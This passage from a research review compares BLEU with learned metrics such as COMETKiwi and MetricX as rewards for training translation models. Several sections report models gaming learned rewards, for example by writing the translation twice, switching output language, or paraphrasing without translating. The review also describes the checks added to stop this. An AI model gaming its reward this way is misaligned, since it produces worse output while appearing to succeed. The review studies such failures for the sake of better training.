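Ive and colleagues also trained a German–English model on the IWSLT 2014 talks and tested it on the captions. The BLEU reward changed the score by 0.1 points on the 2016 and 2017 captions and by 0.5 on COCO. When they left out sentences in which a model had written a placeholder for an unknown word, the gains grew to 0.5, 0.5 and 2.4 points. They take the larger gain on COCO as evidence that the method helps most on unfamiliar text. But COCO was the closest of the three sets to the talks, with a perplexity of 382, compared with 404 for 2017 and 579 for 2016.

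A BLEU reward can improve translation of unfamiliar text without an entropy bonus. Wang and Sennrich used MRT without one and reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar domains. Dai and colleagues tested the bonus directly, but only on familiar text. Over nine runs on IWSLT 2014, likelihood training averaged 27.01 BLEU, an actor-critic model with a BLEU reward averaged 28.04, and the same method with the bonus averaged 28.30. Most of the gain came without the bonus, and training diverged when the bonus was too strong. The bonus helped more in image captioning, where it raised BLEU from 30.90 to 31.44. Dai and colleagues suspect this is because each image has several reference captions, which makes variety more useful.

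In the first GRPO runs of *Omnilingual MT*, which used BLEU and chrF++ as rewards, training on instruction data with a few narrow templates improved results on similar text, but the gains generalised poorly. More varied instructions gave stable gains that carried over to other text.

### Choosing the right sense

Lala and Specia, in *Multimodal Lexical Translation*, built the set of ambiguous words from the Multi30K captions and their translations. A program matched English words with their counterparts in the translations and kept those with more than one counterpart. Native speakers of French and German then removed words they thought had only one sense, along with translations that were wrong in any context. This left 661 English words for French and 745 for German. An example of an ambiguous word is "seal", which is "Siegel" in German if it means a stamp and "Seehund" if it means the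 animal.

Many of the words have one dominant translation. In the German training data, "lean" is translated as "lehnen" 137 times and as something else 16 times. Lala, Madhyastha and Specia report in *Grounded Word Sense Translation* that the most frequent translation is correct in 77% of the French samples and 65% of the German ones. Human annotators needed the image in fewer than 9% of cases, so the sentence usually contains enough context to choose the sense.

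Ive and colleagues used two scores. Lexical translation accuracy gives one point if the correct translation of the ambiguous word appears in the output. The ambiguous lexical index also subtracts a point for a wrong sense. They calculated each score for all test words and again for rare senses, where the correct translation is not the most frequent one in the training data. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

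| Test words and training | French 2016 | French 2017 | French COCO | German 2016 | German 2017 | German COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: likelihood | 81.60 | 79.65 | 74.60 | 65.34 | 70.91 | 67.45 |
| All: BLEU reward | 81.94 | 79.76 | 77.32 | 64.74 | 71.93 | 67.72 |
| All: unsupervised reward | 82.75 | 80.62 | 75.28 | 65.54 | 73.41 | 66.40 |
| Rare: likelihood | 52.81 | 47.80 | 47.16 | 50.95 | 60.00 | 56.56 |
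| Rare: BLEU reward | 53.37 | 45.91 | 49.05 | 50.14 | 60.58 | 58.58 |
| Rare: unsupervised reward | 54.49 | 47.80 | 47.16 | 51.50 | 63.77 | 52.52 |

A model that always chose the most frequent translation would score 0 on the rare senses. All three models get about half of them right, so they make considerable use of context.

In the table from Ive and colleagues, the BLEU reward improved accuracy over likelihood training in nine of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in three: all German words from 2016, rare German senses from 2016 and rare French senses from 2017. The unsupervised reward improved accuracy in eight, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it for both sets of German COCO words. These results don't support their statement that both rewards beat likelihood training everywhere except on rare French senses in COCO.

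The exception they mention comes from the second score and is probably a misprint. For all test words, the second score equals twice the accuracy minus 100. For rare senses, it equals 1.6 times the accuracy minus 60 in French and 1.8 times the accuracy minus 80 in German. Only two values break the pattern, 18.49 for likelihood training and 15.47 for the BLEU reward on rare French COCO senses, and both would fit if swapped. The pattern also means that the second score adds no information beyond the accuracy, so it can't show how often a model wrote a wrong sense rather than leaving the word out.

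Most of the differences amount to a few words. The COCO percentages are based on 441 French and 381 German test words, so the BLEU reward's gain of 2.7 points in French is 12 words, and its German gain is one word. The unsupervised reward's loss of 4 points on rare German senses is probably four words out of 99. Ive and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

Some of the changes probably reflect overall translation quality rather than the handling of ambiguity. Lala and Specia ranked the systems from a 2017 competition by accuracy on ambiguous words, and the result was close to the ranking by METEOR, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95. They attribute this mainly to words like "lean" that are hardly ambiguous in practice. Two results from training with the BLEU reward fit the overall-quality explanation. The largest gain in accuracy, on French COCO, came with a gain of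 1.5 BLEU on the same sentences, and the loss on the German 2016 words came with a loss of 0.9 BLEU.

The unsupervised reward raised accuracy on the German 2017 words by 2.5 points, while BLEU on the same sentences fell by 0.7, so this model would have seemed worse if judged by BLEU alone.

In one French example, the source is "the teen jumps the hill with his bicycle". The models trained with likelihood and with the BLEU reward both translated "hill" as "pente" (slope), and only the model trained with the unsupervised reward used the reference's word, "colline". The German example is less convincing. The first two models translated a gymnast's "outfit" as "Kleidung" (clothing), which the test counts as wrong because the reference has "Outfit". "Kleidung" is an acceptable translation, so the test penalises synonyms to some extent, as BLEU does.

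### The missing comparison

The ambiguous-word results cover only the three models in the table. Neither these results nor the appendix's BLEU, METEOR and TER scores for the same words include ERAC or any BLEU-rewarded model without an entropy bonus. The test therefore can't show whether a plain BLEU reward harms rare senses, or whether the bonus prevents such harm. The case against BLEU here still rests on the mathematics and the experiments that measured peakiness.

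Even with that comparison, measuring only the accuracy of the final translation would miss part of the predicted effect, because the rarer sense can become less probable without changing the greedy output. A test would also have to measure that sense's probability or sample several translations of each sentence.

### Rare words

Ive and colleagues also asked in-house professionals to rank translations from the three models, with higher scores for better translations. For each language, the researchers took 50 samples with source words that occur once in the training data and 50 with words that occur at least ten times (about 40 on average). The more frequent words came from sentences where the three translations differed. The French samples came from COCO and the German ones from the 2016 captions.

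| Source words | Likelihood | BLEU reward | Unsupervised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, seen once | 1.76 | 1.88 | 1.68 |
| French, more frequent | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.86 |
| German, seen once | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
| German, more frequent | 1.93 | 1.83 | 1.94 |

In both languages, the BLEU-rewarded model ranked first on the rarest words and last on the more frequent ones. Most ambiguous words are in the more frequent group, so this result is less favourable to BLEU than the accuracy table is. But each group had only 50 samples, so gaps of 0.02 to 0.12 are weak evidence.

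A better rank does not always produce the right word. For "traveler", which occurs once in the training data, the models produced the German words for "disabled person" (likelihood training), "technician" (BLEU reward) and "man" (unsupervised reward). For "check" in the sense of a bank cheque, which occurs 28 times, none of the three models produced the correct "Scheck".

Ive and colleagues also counted how often each output word occurs in the training data, using only the French COCO sentences that the BLEU-rewarded model translated better than the likelihood model. Both models used more common words than the references did, but the difference was smaller for the BLEU-rewarded model. The choice of sentences weakens this result, because a translation that improves usually moves closer to the reference, and its vocabulary would tend to do the same. Counting the words in all the translations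 would be a fairer test of vocabulary range.

### A reward for fluency and meaning

Anuchitanukul and Ive (2022), in *SURF*, replaced BLEU with a reward that scores fluency and similarity of meaning instead of counting shared words. Fluency is measured by how probable the output is under a GPT language model, and similarity by the angle between the vectors that a multilingual network produces for the source and the output. Both scores are scaled against those of the reference translation, although the output can score higher than the reference. The reward for each word is the change it causes in the total score, so the model gets a signal at every step.

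They trained German–English Transformers on 13 million pairs of film and television subtitles and tested them on subtitles and on the IWSLT 2014 talks. They tried both rewards with four actor-critic methods. In two, the critic estimates the value of every possible next word, and in the other two it estimates a single value for the sentence so far. Each kind has a synchronous version, in which parallel copies of the model update together, and an asynchronous version, in which they update one by one. None has an entropy term in its objective. The table gives BLEU scores.

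| Method | Subtitles, BLEU reward | Subtitles, SURF | Talks, BLEU reward | Talks, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 33.3 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Value per word, synchronous | 34.6 | 35.2 | 32.4 | 33.1 |
| Value per word, asynchronous | 35.0 | 35.5 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Single value, synchronous | 32.9 | 33.4 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Single value, asynchronous | 28.3 | 35.8 | 22.2 | 32.8 |

Training with a BLEU reward and a critic that estimates a value for every word raised the score by more than 5 points on talks that the model had not trained on. This is further evidence that a BLEU reward can help on unfamiliar text without an entropy bonus. The gain is far larger than the 0.8 points in Wang and Sennrich's experiment. Length may be part of the reason, since subtitles are usually short, while each test item from the talks contains several sentences.

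The training method mattered more than the choice of reward. The same BLEU reward gained 5.5 points on the talks with one method and lost 5.1 with another, while SURF beat BLEU by only 0.5 to 0.8 points in three of the four methods. Anuchitanukul and Ive attribute BLEU's collapse in the fourth to its sparse signal combined with noisy asynchronous updates. SURF's lead is still notable because the models were scored with BLEU, which SURF did not use as its reward. Training with SURF took three to five days, compared with about one day for BLEU.

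Anuchitanukul and Ive found that BLEU-rewarded models with a single-value critic scored higher on fluency than the SURF models but lower on similarity to the source. They attribute this to output that repeats the same meaning in different words. Ive, who speaks both languages, also ranked 50 translations from each test set. On the talks, the likelihood model scored 0.06, the BLEU-rewarded model 0.48 and the SURF model 0.60. On subtitles, the scores were 0.10, 0.08 and 0.20, so the BLEU reward's 1.7-point gain there did not improve the ranking. An author's ranking is weak evidence, but it agrees with the automatic scores on the talks.

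The main results do not include a test of ambiguous words. In one example, a speaker describes houses where people speak six or seven languages because of "Mischehen" (mixed marriages). The BLEU-rewarded model left out the reason but wrote an otherwise fluent sentence. The SURF model wrongly wrote that the languages were "based on the basic language". The BLEU calculation predicts omission for a word with many unlikely translations, though a single example proves little.

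### Rewards for particular words

More recent work has tried to improve word choice by including it in the reward. *TAT-R1* (2025) combines COMET with rewards for terminology. A word-alignment model finds the words in the reference and in the output that correspond to the key words of the source. One reward is the share of the reference's key words that also appear in the output, and another covers their order. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* adopts the terminology reward from *TAT-R1*. Such rewards give more weight than BLEU to the words that carry the meaning, but matching against one reference can still penalise a correct synonym.

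*Mending the Holes* (2026) trains a model on sentences that have no human translation. The reward combines a learned quality metric with checks on word alignment and output language, which are meant to stop the model from exploiting weaknesses in the metric.

To translate words it has never learned, a model needs information in the prompt as well as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and chrF as the reward. With dictionary entries, example translations and grammar passages in the prompt, the training reward reached 0.68. Without the dictionary entries it reached 0.62, and with none of the three it levelled off near 0.29 by step 50. The dictionary entries probably help because they make an unfamiliar word much more likely to appear in the model's sampled translations.

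## Experiments that compare BLEU with learned and mixed rewards

In experiments that change only the reward and keep the model and training data fixed, a model trained on BLEU usually scores higher on BLEU than one trained on a learned metric, but lower on learned metrics. Adding the two rewards together usually keeps most of both gains. The scoring is automatic, so the results are less convincing the more closely the scoring metric is related to the reward.

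### Three rewards for the same model

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 13,130 Chinese-English sentence pairs, half in each direction. One run used BLEU as the reward, another used COMETKiwi, and a third used their sum, with BLEU on its scale from 0 to 1. They tested the models on recent test sets from WMT, an annual translation competition. They scored the translations with BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, a learned metric that also compares the output with the reference.

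The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last row shows results for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same sentence pairs. Feng and colleagues do not report BLEU for that model on these test sets.

| Training | Chinese–English BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | English–Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
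| BLEU reward | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi reward | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 69.29 | 84.80 | – | 67.25 | 74.29 |

On Chinese–English, the BLEU reward raised BLEU by 5.3 points and lowered the two learned metrics, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, by about 2.9 points each. The COMETKiwi reward lowered BLEU and raised both learned metrics. On English–Chinese, the BLEU reward raised BLEU by 9 points, COMETKiwi by 1.2 and XCOMET by 0.4, while the COMETKiwi reward lowered BLEU by 8 points.

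The mixed reward produced higher BLEU than the BLEU reward did, by 0.4 to 2.6 points, in both translation directions and also with the 3-billion-parameter model. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance, but adding COMETKiwi clearly didn't lower BLEU.

Whether the two metrics pull against each other seems to depend on how good the model is at the start. The smaller model started from 14.26 BLEU on Chinese–English and 15.90 on English–Chinese. For this model, the BLEU reward raised COMETKiwi in both directions, and the COMETKiwi reward raised BLEU in both directions, by 4.2 and 8.4 points. A weak model can improve its wording and its accuracy at the same time. The larger model had fewer gross errors to fix, so a change of wording was more likely to please one metric at the expense of the other. (Some of the smaller model's gain may just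 be learning to write a translation and nothing else, because neither starting model had any instruction tuning.)

Supervised fine-tuning scored 2.7 to 4.1 points higher than training with BLEU as the only reward, on both learned metrics and in both translation directions. It used the same references and less computation. The mixed reward scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in all four comparisons.

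Feng and colleagues also tested the models on three language pairs that were not in the training data. They compared the models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned relative of the starting model.

| Model | English–Japanese BLEU | XCOMET | German–English BLEU | XCOMET | German–Chinese BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.91 | 63.74 | 41.17 | 87.45 | 35.25 | 84.43 |
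| BLEU reward | 14.94 | 60.65 | 40.01 | 85.25 | 37.00 | 83.86 |
| COMETKiwi reward | 14.12 | 71.95 | 33.19 | 87.68 | 22.83 | 87.66 |
| Sum of both | 20.27 | 68.49 | 43.17 | 88.69 | 21.41 | 88.69 |

The BLEU-rewarded model had lower XCOMET than the instruction-tuned model on all three language pairs and lower BLEU on two of them, so little of what it learned from the reward carried over to these pairs. The COMETKiwi-rewarded model had higher XCOMET than the instruction-tuned model on all three pairs but much lower BLEU.

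The mixed reward looks best on the first two pairs, but some of its figures may be wrong. Its XCOMET scores for the two German pairs are identical to two decimals, and so are its COMETKiwi scores (68.74), so one set was probably copied by mistake. Its BLEU on German–Chinese is also oddly low, since it had the highest BLEU everywhere else. The English–Japanese figures don't have these problems, and the mixed reward improved both metrics there.

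### Is XCOMET an independent judge?

In these results, the case for learned rewards depends heavily on XCOMET, which Feng and colleagues describe as an independent evaluation. XCOMET was not one of the rewards and, unlike COMETKiwi, it uses the reference translation. But the translation company Unbabel published both metrics, and the teams that developed them overlap. If the metrics share a weakness, a model that exploits it in COMETKiwi will also score well on XCOMET.

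On English–Chinese, the three rewards changed the larger model's COMETKiwi score by 1.2, 8.7 and 6.1 points, and its XCOMET score by a similar 0.4, 9.5 and 6.5. Similar changes would be expected whether both metrics measured quality accurately or had the same blind spots. But when the smaller model trained on BLEU, its English–Chinese COMETKiwi score rose by 8.5 points while its XCOMET score fell by 1.5.

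*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal et al., 2025), cited in *Mending the Holes*, examined this problem in systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. Scoring the chosen translations with the same metric or a related one distorted the scores and reduced their agreement with human judgements. Training on a metric gives a model even more opportunity to fit the metric's quirks.

Other papers make similar assumptions about independence. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* uses COMETKiwi as half of its reward and describes COMET-22 as having no overlap with the reward family, although both are Unbabel metrics. The paper's main score, chrF++, is a much better check because it only compares characters and words with the reference.

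The overlap also affects the main comparisons. Feng and colleagues rank systems by the average of BLEU, COMETKiwi and XCOMET. On English–Chinese, their 7-billion-parameter model with the mixed reward averages 62.25, slightly above the 61.86 of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. But the model was trained with BLEU and COMETKiwi as its reward. On XCOMET, which was not part of the reward, it leads GPT-4o by 0.9 points on English–Chinese and trails by about 1 point on Chinese–English.

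BLEU is far less closely related to COMETKiwi, but it can't show whether the translations are good either. When training with the COMETKiwi reward lowers BLEU by 8 points, the new translations may be good paraphrases or bad translations, and people have to read them to find out which.

### When a model exploits a learned metric

Some of the BLEU lost when training with a learned reward reflects real damage to the translations. Ye and colleagues compared five rewards on their multi-domain data: BLEU, COMET, COMETKiwi, BLEU plus COMET, and BLEU plus COMETKiwi, with every metric scaled from 0 to 1. When a learned metric was the only reward, its score stayed high while BLEU fell quickly. They attribute the fall to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source.

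Ye and colleagues show this with a training curve but don't count how often either habit occurred. BLEU easily penalises copying, since Chinese words left in an English translation will not match an English reference. It is harder to distinguish a vague paraphrase from a good one using BLEU alone. They chose BLEU plus COMET as the reward for their final models, and both metrics rose together. Those models were also trained on worked examples of reasoning before reward training, so the added BLEU term may not account for all of the improvement.

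A clearer failure comes from *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026). Round-trip training needs text in only one language. The model translates an English sentence into, say, Wolof, then translates its Wolof back into English. The reward measures how closely the result matches the original. BLEU can serve as this reward, with the original English as the reference instead of a human translation.

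Attia and Fikri applied GRPO to two sizes of NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages. The model translates English text into another language and then back into English. They used the reward to train only the step back into English, but the same network does both steps, so translation into the other language can improve too. For example, the 600-million-parameter model's score on Central Aymara rose from 24.38 to 28.13 chrF++ when it was trained with a chrF++ reward.

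The method has a loophole, because an intermediate translation that is nonsense to a speaker of the language could still lead back to the right English sentence. To check for this, Attia and Fikri measured how probable the translations were under separate language models for each language. The probability rose for five of the six languages and fell very slightly for Bhojpuri.

They then compared rewards in six combinations of model size and language. Training with the BLEU reward raised chrF++ scores by 1.60 points on average, compared with 2.41 for BLEU plus chrF++ and 2.47 for chrF++ alone. BLEU gives a weaker signal when few whole words match, which is common when the model barely knows the language. The test also favours chrF++, since it is both a reward and the test metric. The overlap is only partial, because the reward compares two English sentences, while the test compares the model's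 translation into the other language with a human translation.

When Attia and Fikri used the learned metric BLEURT as the reward, training failed. The BLEURT score of the English sentences rose, but the chrF++ score of the Central Aymara translations collapsed. BLEURT compared only English with English, so the failure can't have been caused by BLEURT scoring Aymara poorly. Attia and Fikri call the failure reward over-optimisation. They tried this with one language and the smaller model.

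### Repairing a learned reward

*Mending the Holes* gives the most detailed account of how models exploit learned metrics. The Carnegie Mellon University team trained without reference translations, so they couldn't use BLEU as the reward. They used MetricX, which can score a translation from the source alone, on a scale from −25 to 0.

Training with MetricX as the only reward caused several problems in the models' translations. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote its translation twice in every output. MetricX also accepts a reference translation in its input, and the second copy probably served as the reference, so the first copy matched it perfectly. Larger models instead wrote in the wrong language, paraphrased the source without translating it, or added or omitted content.

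XCOMET has some of the same weaknesses, although a different organisation developed it. A Korean translation scored 97.90 out of 100 on XCOMET when the model should have translated the English sentence into Chinese. BLEU would have given it close to zero, because Korean words don't match a Chinese reference.

The team added two checks to the reward. A language identifier looks at each output, and an output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible score. For the rest, the reward is

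$$r = \text{MetricX} + \alpha F$$

where F measures how well the words of the source and the output correspond. A separate network pairs up words with similar meanings. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the output, recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the source, and F is their harmonic mean. Added content lowers the precision and omissions lower the recall.

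The table shows what each part contributed for LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. The version of BLEU used here splits text in all languages into word pieces in the same way. The BLEU and XCOMET scores are for translation from the main test languages. Any output in the wrong language gets the lowest XCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
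|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The third row matters most for the choice of a judge. The reward was MetricX and the judge was XCOMET, which came from another developer. Both metrics improved, but BLEU fell by more than three points. The team attributes the drop to added content, and the average output length of 79 tokens, against 62 for the references, seems to support this. But the starting model's outputs were even longer and scored higher on BLEU, so length can't be the whole explanation. Adding word alignment raised BLEU by 5.7 points and lowered XCOMET by only 0.6 points.

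The team also used BLEU to choose the weight α, reasoning that training on a neural metric may inflate neural scores. On the validation data, MetricX was best at α = 0, XCOMET at α = 5 and BLEU at α = 20, so they chose 20. Raising α from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 and lowered XCOMET from 73.58 to 72.53. At 25, all three metrics were worse than at 20. As a further check, the team had the language model Gemini 3 Flash rate translations from before and after training with the full reward, and the average rating rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

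A reward without BLEU can avoid such failures. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* trained NLLB with a reward that averaged COMETKiwi and LaBSE, a network that compares the meaning of the source and the output. The chrF++ score rose for all 13 languages, by as much as 5.03 points for Traditional Chinese. COMETKiwi and LaBSE scores have a correlation of only 0.53 across a sample of about 5,000 translations, so an output that exploits one may still do badly on the other. A KL penalty also kept the model close to its starting point, whereas Feng and colleagues used no such penalty in the experiment where their COMETKiwi reward lowered BLEU.

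Results were still mixed for some languages. For Yoruba, the larger model gained 0.12 chrF++ but lost 0.006 on COMET-22, and the paper suggests reward hacking as a possible cause. COMETKiwi was also worse than LaBSE at ranking Yoruba translations of known quality, with absolute correlations of 0.81 for COMETKiwi and 0.94 for LaBSE. Learned metrics are trained on human ratings, which are scarce for languages like Yoruba.

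### How mixing works inside GRPO

GRPO's group normalisation determines how much each part of a mixed reward counts. Let $B_i$ be the BLEU score of output i, $K_i$ its learned score and w the weight on the learned score. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(B_i - \bar B) + w\,(K_i - \bar K)}{\text{std}(B + wK)}$$

where $\bar B$ and $\bar K$ are the averages of the group. The averages drop out, so it makes no difference that COMETKiwi scores are typically around 0.7 and BLEU scores around 0.3. A component counts only as far as it varies among the samples.

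Suppose BLEU has a standard deviation of 0.10 within a group, COMETKiwi has one of 0.02, and the two are uncorrelated. If they are added without weights, BLEU accounts for 96% of the total variance (0.0100 of 0.0104), so the advantages are nearly the same as with BLEU alone. COMETKiwi would need a weight of 5 to have as much influence as BLEU.

The three medication sentences show the effect this can have. The COMETKiwi scores in the table are invented, on the assumption that the dangerous error lowers the score only slightly. The last four columns are GRPO advantages.

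| Output | BLEU+1 | COMETKiwi (invented) | BLEU+1 only | COMETKiwi only | Plain sum | Sum with w = 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor says you must discontinue the medication | 0.661 | 0.84 | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.93 | +1.41 |
| the doctor says you must double the medication | 0.661 | 0.78 | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.46 | −0.71 |
| the physician says you must discontinue the medication | 0.369 | 0.84 | −1.41 | +0.71 | −1.39 | −0.71 |

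The plain sum of the two components still makes the dangerous sentence that doubles the dose more likely and the faithful paraphrase less likely. At a weight of about 4.9, the two components vary equally. Only the first candidate then gains probability, and the sentence that doubles the dose ties with the faithful paraphrase. The paraphrase scores higher only at a higher weight.

Dividing each component by its own standard deviation within each group would automatically give the components equal influence, but it would also give full weight to meaningless differences. If eight translations are equally good and their COMETKiwi scores differ by 0.001, those differences would count as much as a large gap in BLEU.

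A reward component with little influence overall can still determine the advantages in some groups. If a group contains only the sentences with "discontinue" and "double", their BLEU scores are tied and the model learns nothing from them. Adding COMETKiwi with any positive weight produces advantages of +1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, however small. COMETKiwi therefore breaks the tie when BLEU gives a synonym and an error the same score.

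This may help explain the results of Feng and colleagues. Their mixed reward was an unweighted sum of the two metrics, and it still produced 70–75% of the COMETKiwi gain from the COMETKiwi reward, in both directions and with both model sizes. They do not report how much each metric varied within groups, so the actual balance between them is unknown.

### A small weight on a large scale

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, varied the weight directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to translate English literature into Chinese. A large language model first wrote several translations of each sentence, revised them and scored them. Lin and colleagues used the best ones for supervised fine-tuning, and trained a separate reward model to predict which of two translations had the higher score. They then applied GRPO with the reward

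$$r = r_{\text{learned}} + 0.05 \cdot \text{BLEU} + r_{\text{format}}$$

where the format term is 0 for an output in the required format and −5 otherwise.

BLEU runs from 0 to 100 in this formula, so with a weight of 0.05 the BLEU term can range from 0 to 5, while the learned score typically lies between −3 and 3. If one sample scores 10 BLEU points higher than another, the BLEU term adds 0.5 more to its reward. On the 0-to-1 scale that Feng and colleagues used, the equivalent weight would be 5.

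Lin and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rate the translations on three scales. The table shows the ratings on two of these scales, including the one the researchers treat as their main result.

| Weight on learned score | Weight on BLEU | Main rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 65.74 | 72.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 64.48 | 69.71 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 66.10 | 71.86 |
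| 1 | 0.05 | 67.25 | 73.11 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 66.80 | 73.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 65.49 | 72.75 |

Neither BLEU nor the learned reward improved the main rating on its own, and the learned reward lowered it by 1.3 points. Combining them, with a BLEU weight of 0.05, raised it by 1.5 points. The two rewards apparently offset each other's errors, and BLEU is useful here even though good literary translations differ widely in wording.

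Lin and colleagues take the result for BLEU alone as evidence that the learned score captures qualities that n-gram overlap misses. The gain from mixing the two rewards is better evidence for this than the two single-reward runs, because BLEU alone did better than the learned score alone on both ratings.

The best weight is less certain than the table suggests. The second rating was highest at 0.1, and the two settings differ by less than half a point on either scale. Three repeated evaluations of the same model differed by only 0.02 points, but this measures the rater's consistency, and repeated training runs might differ by more. The BLEU-only run also had a weaker format penalty relative to BLEU. With BLEU at full weight on a scale of 100, the penalty was worth only 5 BLEU points, far less than in the other runs.

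The right weight will not carry over from one project to another. It depends on the scale of each metric and on how much the samples differ, which depends on the model, the sampling temperature and the text. Researchers could measure the spread of each component within groups before choosing a weight, but none of these papers reports that spread.

### Ranking similar translations

Giving a learned metric more weight helps only if the metric ranks the samples in a group correctly. This is harder than telling a good system from a bad one, because the samples come from the same model and often differ by a word or two. The reward model of Lin and colleagues chose the better of two translations in 72% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two translations had similar quality scores, it chose the better one about 68% of the time.

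*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several reward models rank translations of the same sentence. A large version of COMETKiwi put 60% of pairs in the right order on average, compared with 40% for random scores, which fall below 50% because the test also counts ties. On a set of difficult sentences with idioms, slang and technical terms, COMETKiwi's accuracy was 47%, close to the 45% for random scores.

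The difficult set pairs an expert human translation, treated as the better one, with the best of four machine translations, selected with BLEURT. The human translation is probably better for most of these sentences, but not all. Even so, a COMETKiwi reward would often train a model toward worse translations of such text.

Language models that rate one translation at a time often give every candidate top marks, even when the candidates differ clearly in quality, which gives GRPO no learning signal. In a mixed reward, BLEU alone would then determine how the candidates rank, so mixing would not provide the protection it is supposed to.

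Yang and colleagues address this by having the reward model read all the candidates together and rank them. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 51% to 89%. Their own 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained to rank this way, reached 74%. Using it as the reward in GRPO raised BLEURT scores by an average of 7.5 points over supervised fine-tuning for translation from English into seven languages. They did not combine it with BLEU.

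## Studies in which people judged the output

When people compare translations from before and after training with a BLEU reward, they usually notice little difference, even if BLEU has risen. The samples are small, and ratings rose slightly in some studies and fell slightly in others. The clearest improvement people have found is in Wang and Sennrich's study, where translations of text unlike the training data contained fewer hallucinations after training.

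### Google's 2016 system

The best-known test comes from Wu and colleagues at Google. They trained an English–French model on likelihood for about six days using 96 graphics processors, then for about three more days on the mixed loss with the GLEU reward. They did the same for English–German, with 5 million sentence pairs instead of 36 million. The table gives test-set BLEU for single models (averaged over eight) and for all eight translating together.

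| Model | English–French, likelihood | English–French, with reward | English–German, likelihood | English–German, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 38.95 | 39.92 | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| Eight together | 40.35 | 41.16 | 26.20 | 26.30 |

Training with the reward raised the BLEU score of a single English–French model by about one point. It did not improve the English–German score, although that score had risen by about 0.4 on the development data.

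A change to beam search gave much of the same benefit as the reward. Wu and colleagues adjusted the search to stop favouring short outputs and to penalise translations that skipped part of the source. With plain beam search, the likelihood model scored 30.3 on the French development data and the reward-trained model 32.0. With the adjusted search, they scored 31.4 and 32.2. The reward's advantage shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8, apparently because the reward had mainly taught the model to translate the whole sentence.

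For 500 English–French sentences, raters fluent in both languages scored four translations side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Eight models, likelihood | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Eight models, with reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

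Sample size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Between the phrase-based system and the likelihood models, the rating rose by 0.59 for 3.35 BLEU points, or about 0.18 per point. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain would have raised the rating by 0.14. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied, but if the difference between a sentence's two ratings had a standard deviation of 1, then 500 sentences would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.09. The test would then probably have detected a gain of 0.14. It could easily have missed a smaller one, but a smaller one would mean that this BLEU gain improved the ratings less per point than the earlier gain did.

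People can sometimes notice a gain of 0.8 BLEU points. In Wang and Sennrich's study, raters found clearly fewer hallucinations after a gain of that size. But the model in that study made gross errors on unfamiliar text, whereas Google's English–French models were already fairly close to the human translation.

Choshen and colleagues got a BLEU gain with a constant reward, which gives some support to the third explanation, a mismatch between BLEU and quality. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not reproduce that gain.

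Because of the ratings, Wu and colleagues left reward training out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger datasets. Without it, the new system still closed 58% to 87% of the gap in ratings between the phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

### Rewards for meaning, judged by people

If BLEU is a poor match for human judgement, a reward that measures meaning should produce translations that people prefer. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested this with a reward called SimiLe. A small network, trained on 16.8 million pairs of paraphrases, represents a sentence as the average of the vectors of its word pieces. The similarity SIM of a reference r and an output h is the cosine of the angle between their two averages, and the reward is

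$$\text{SimiLe} = \text{SIM}(r,h)\cdot \exp\left(0.25\left(1 - \frac{\max(|r|,|h|)}{\min(|r|,|h|)}\right)\right)$$

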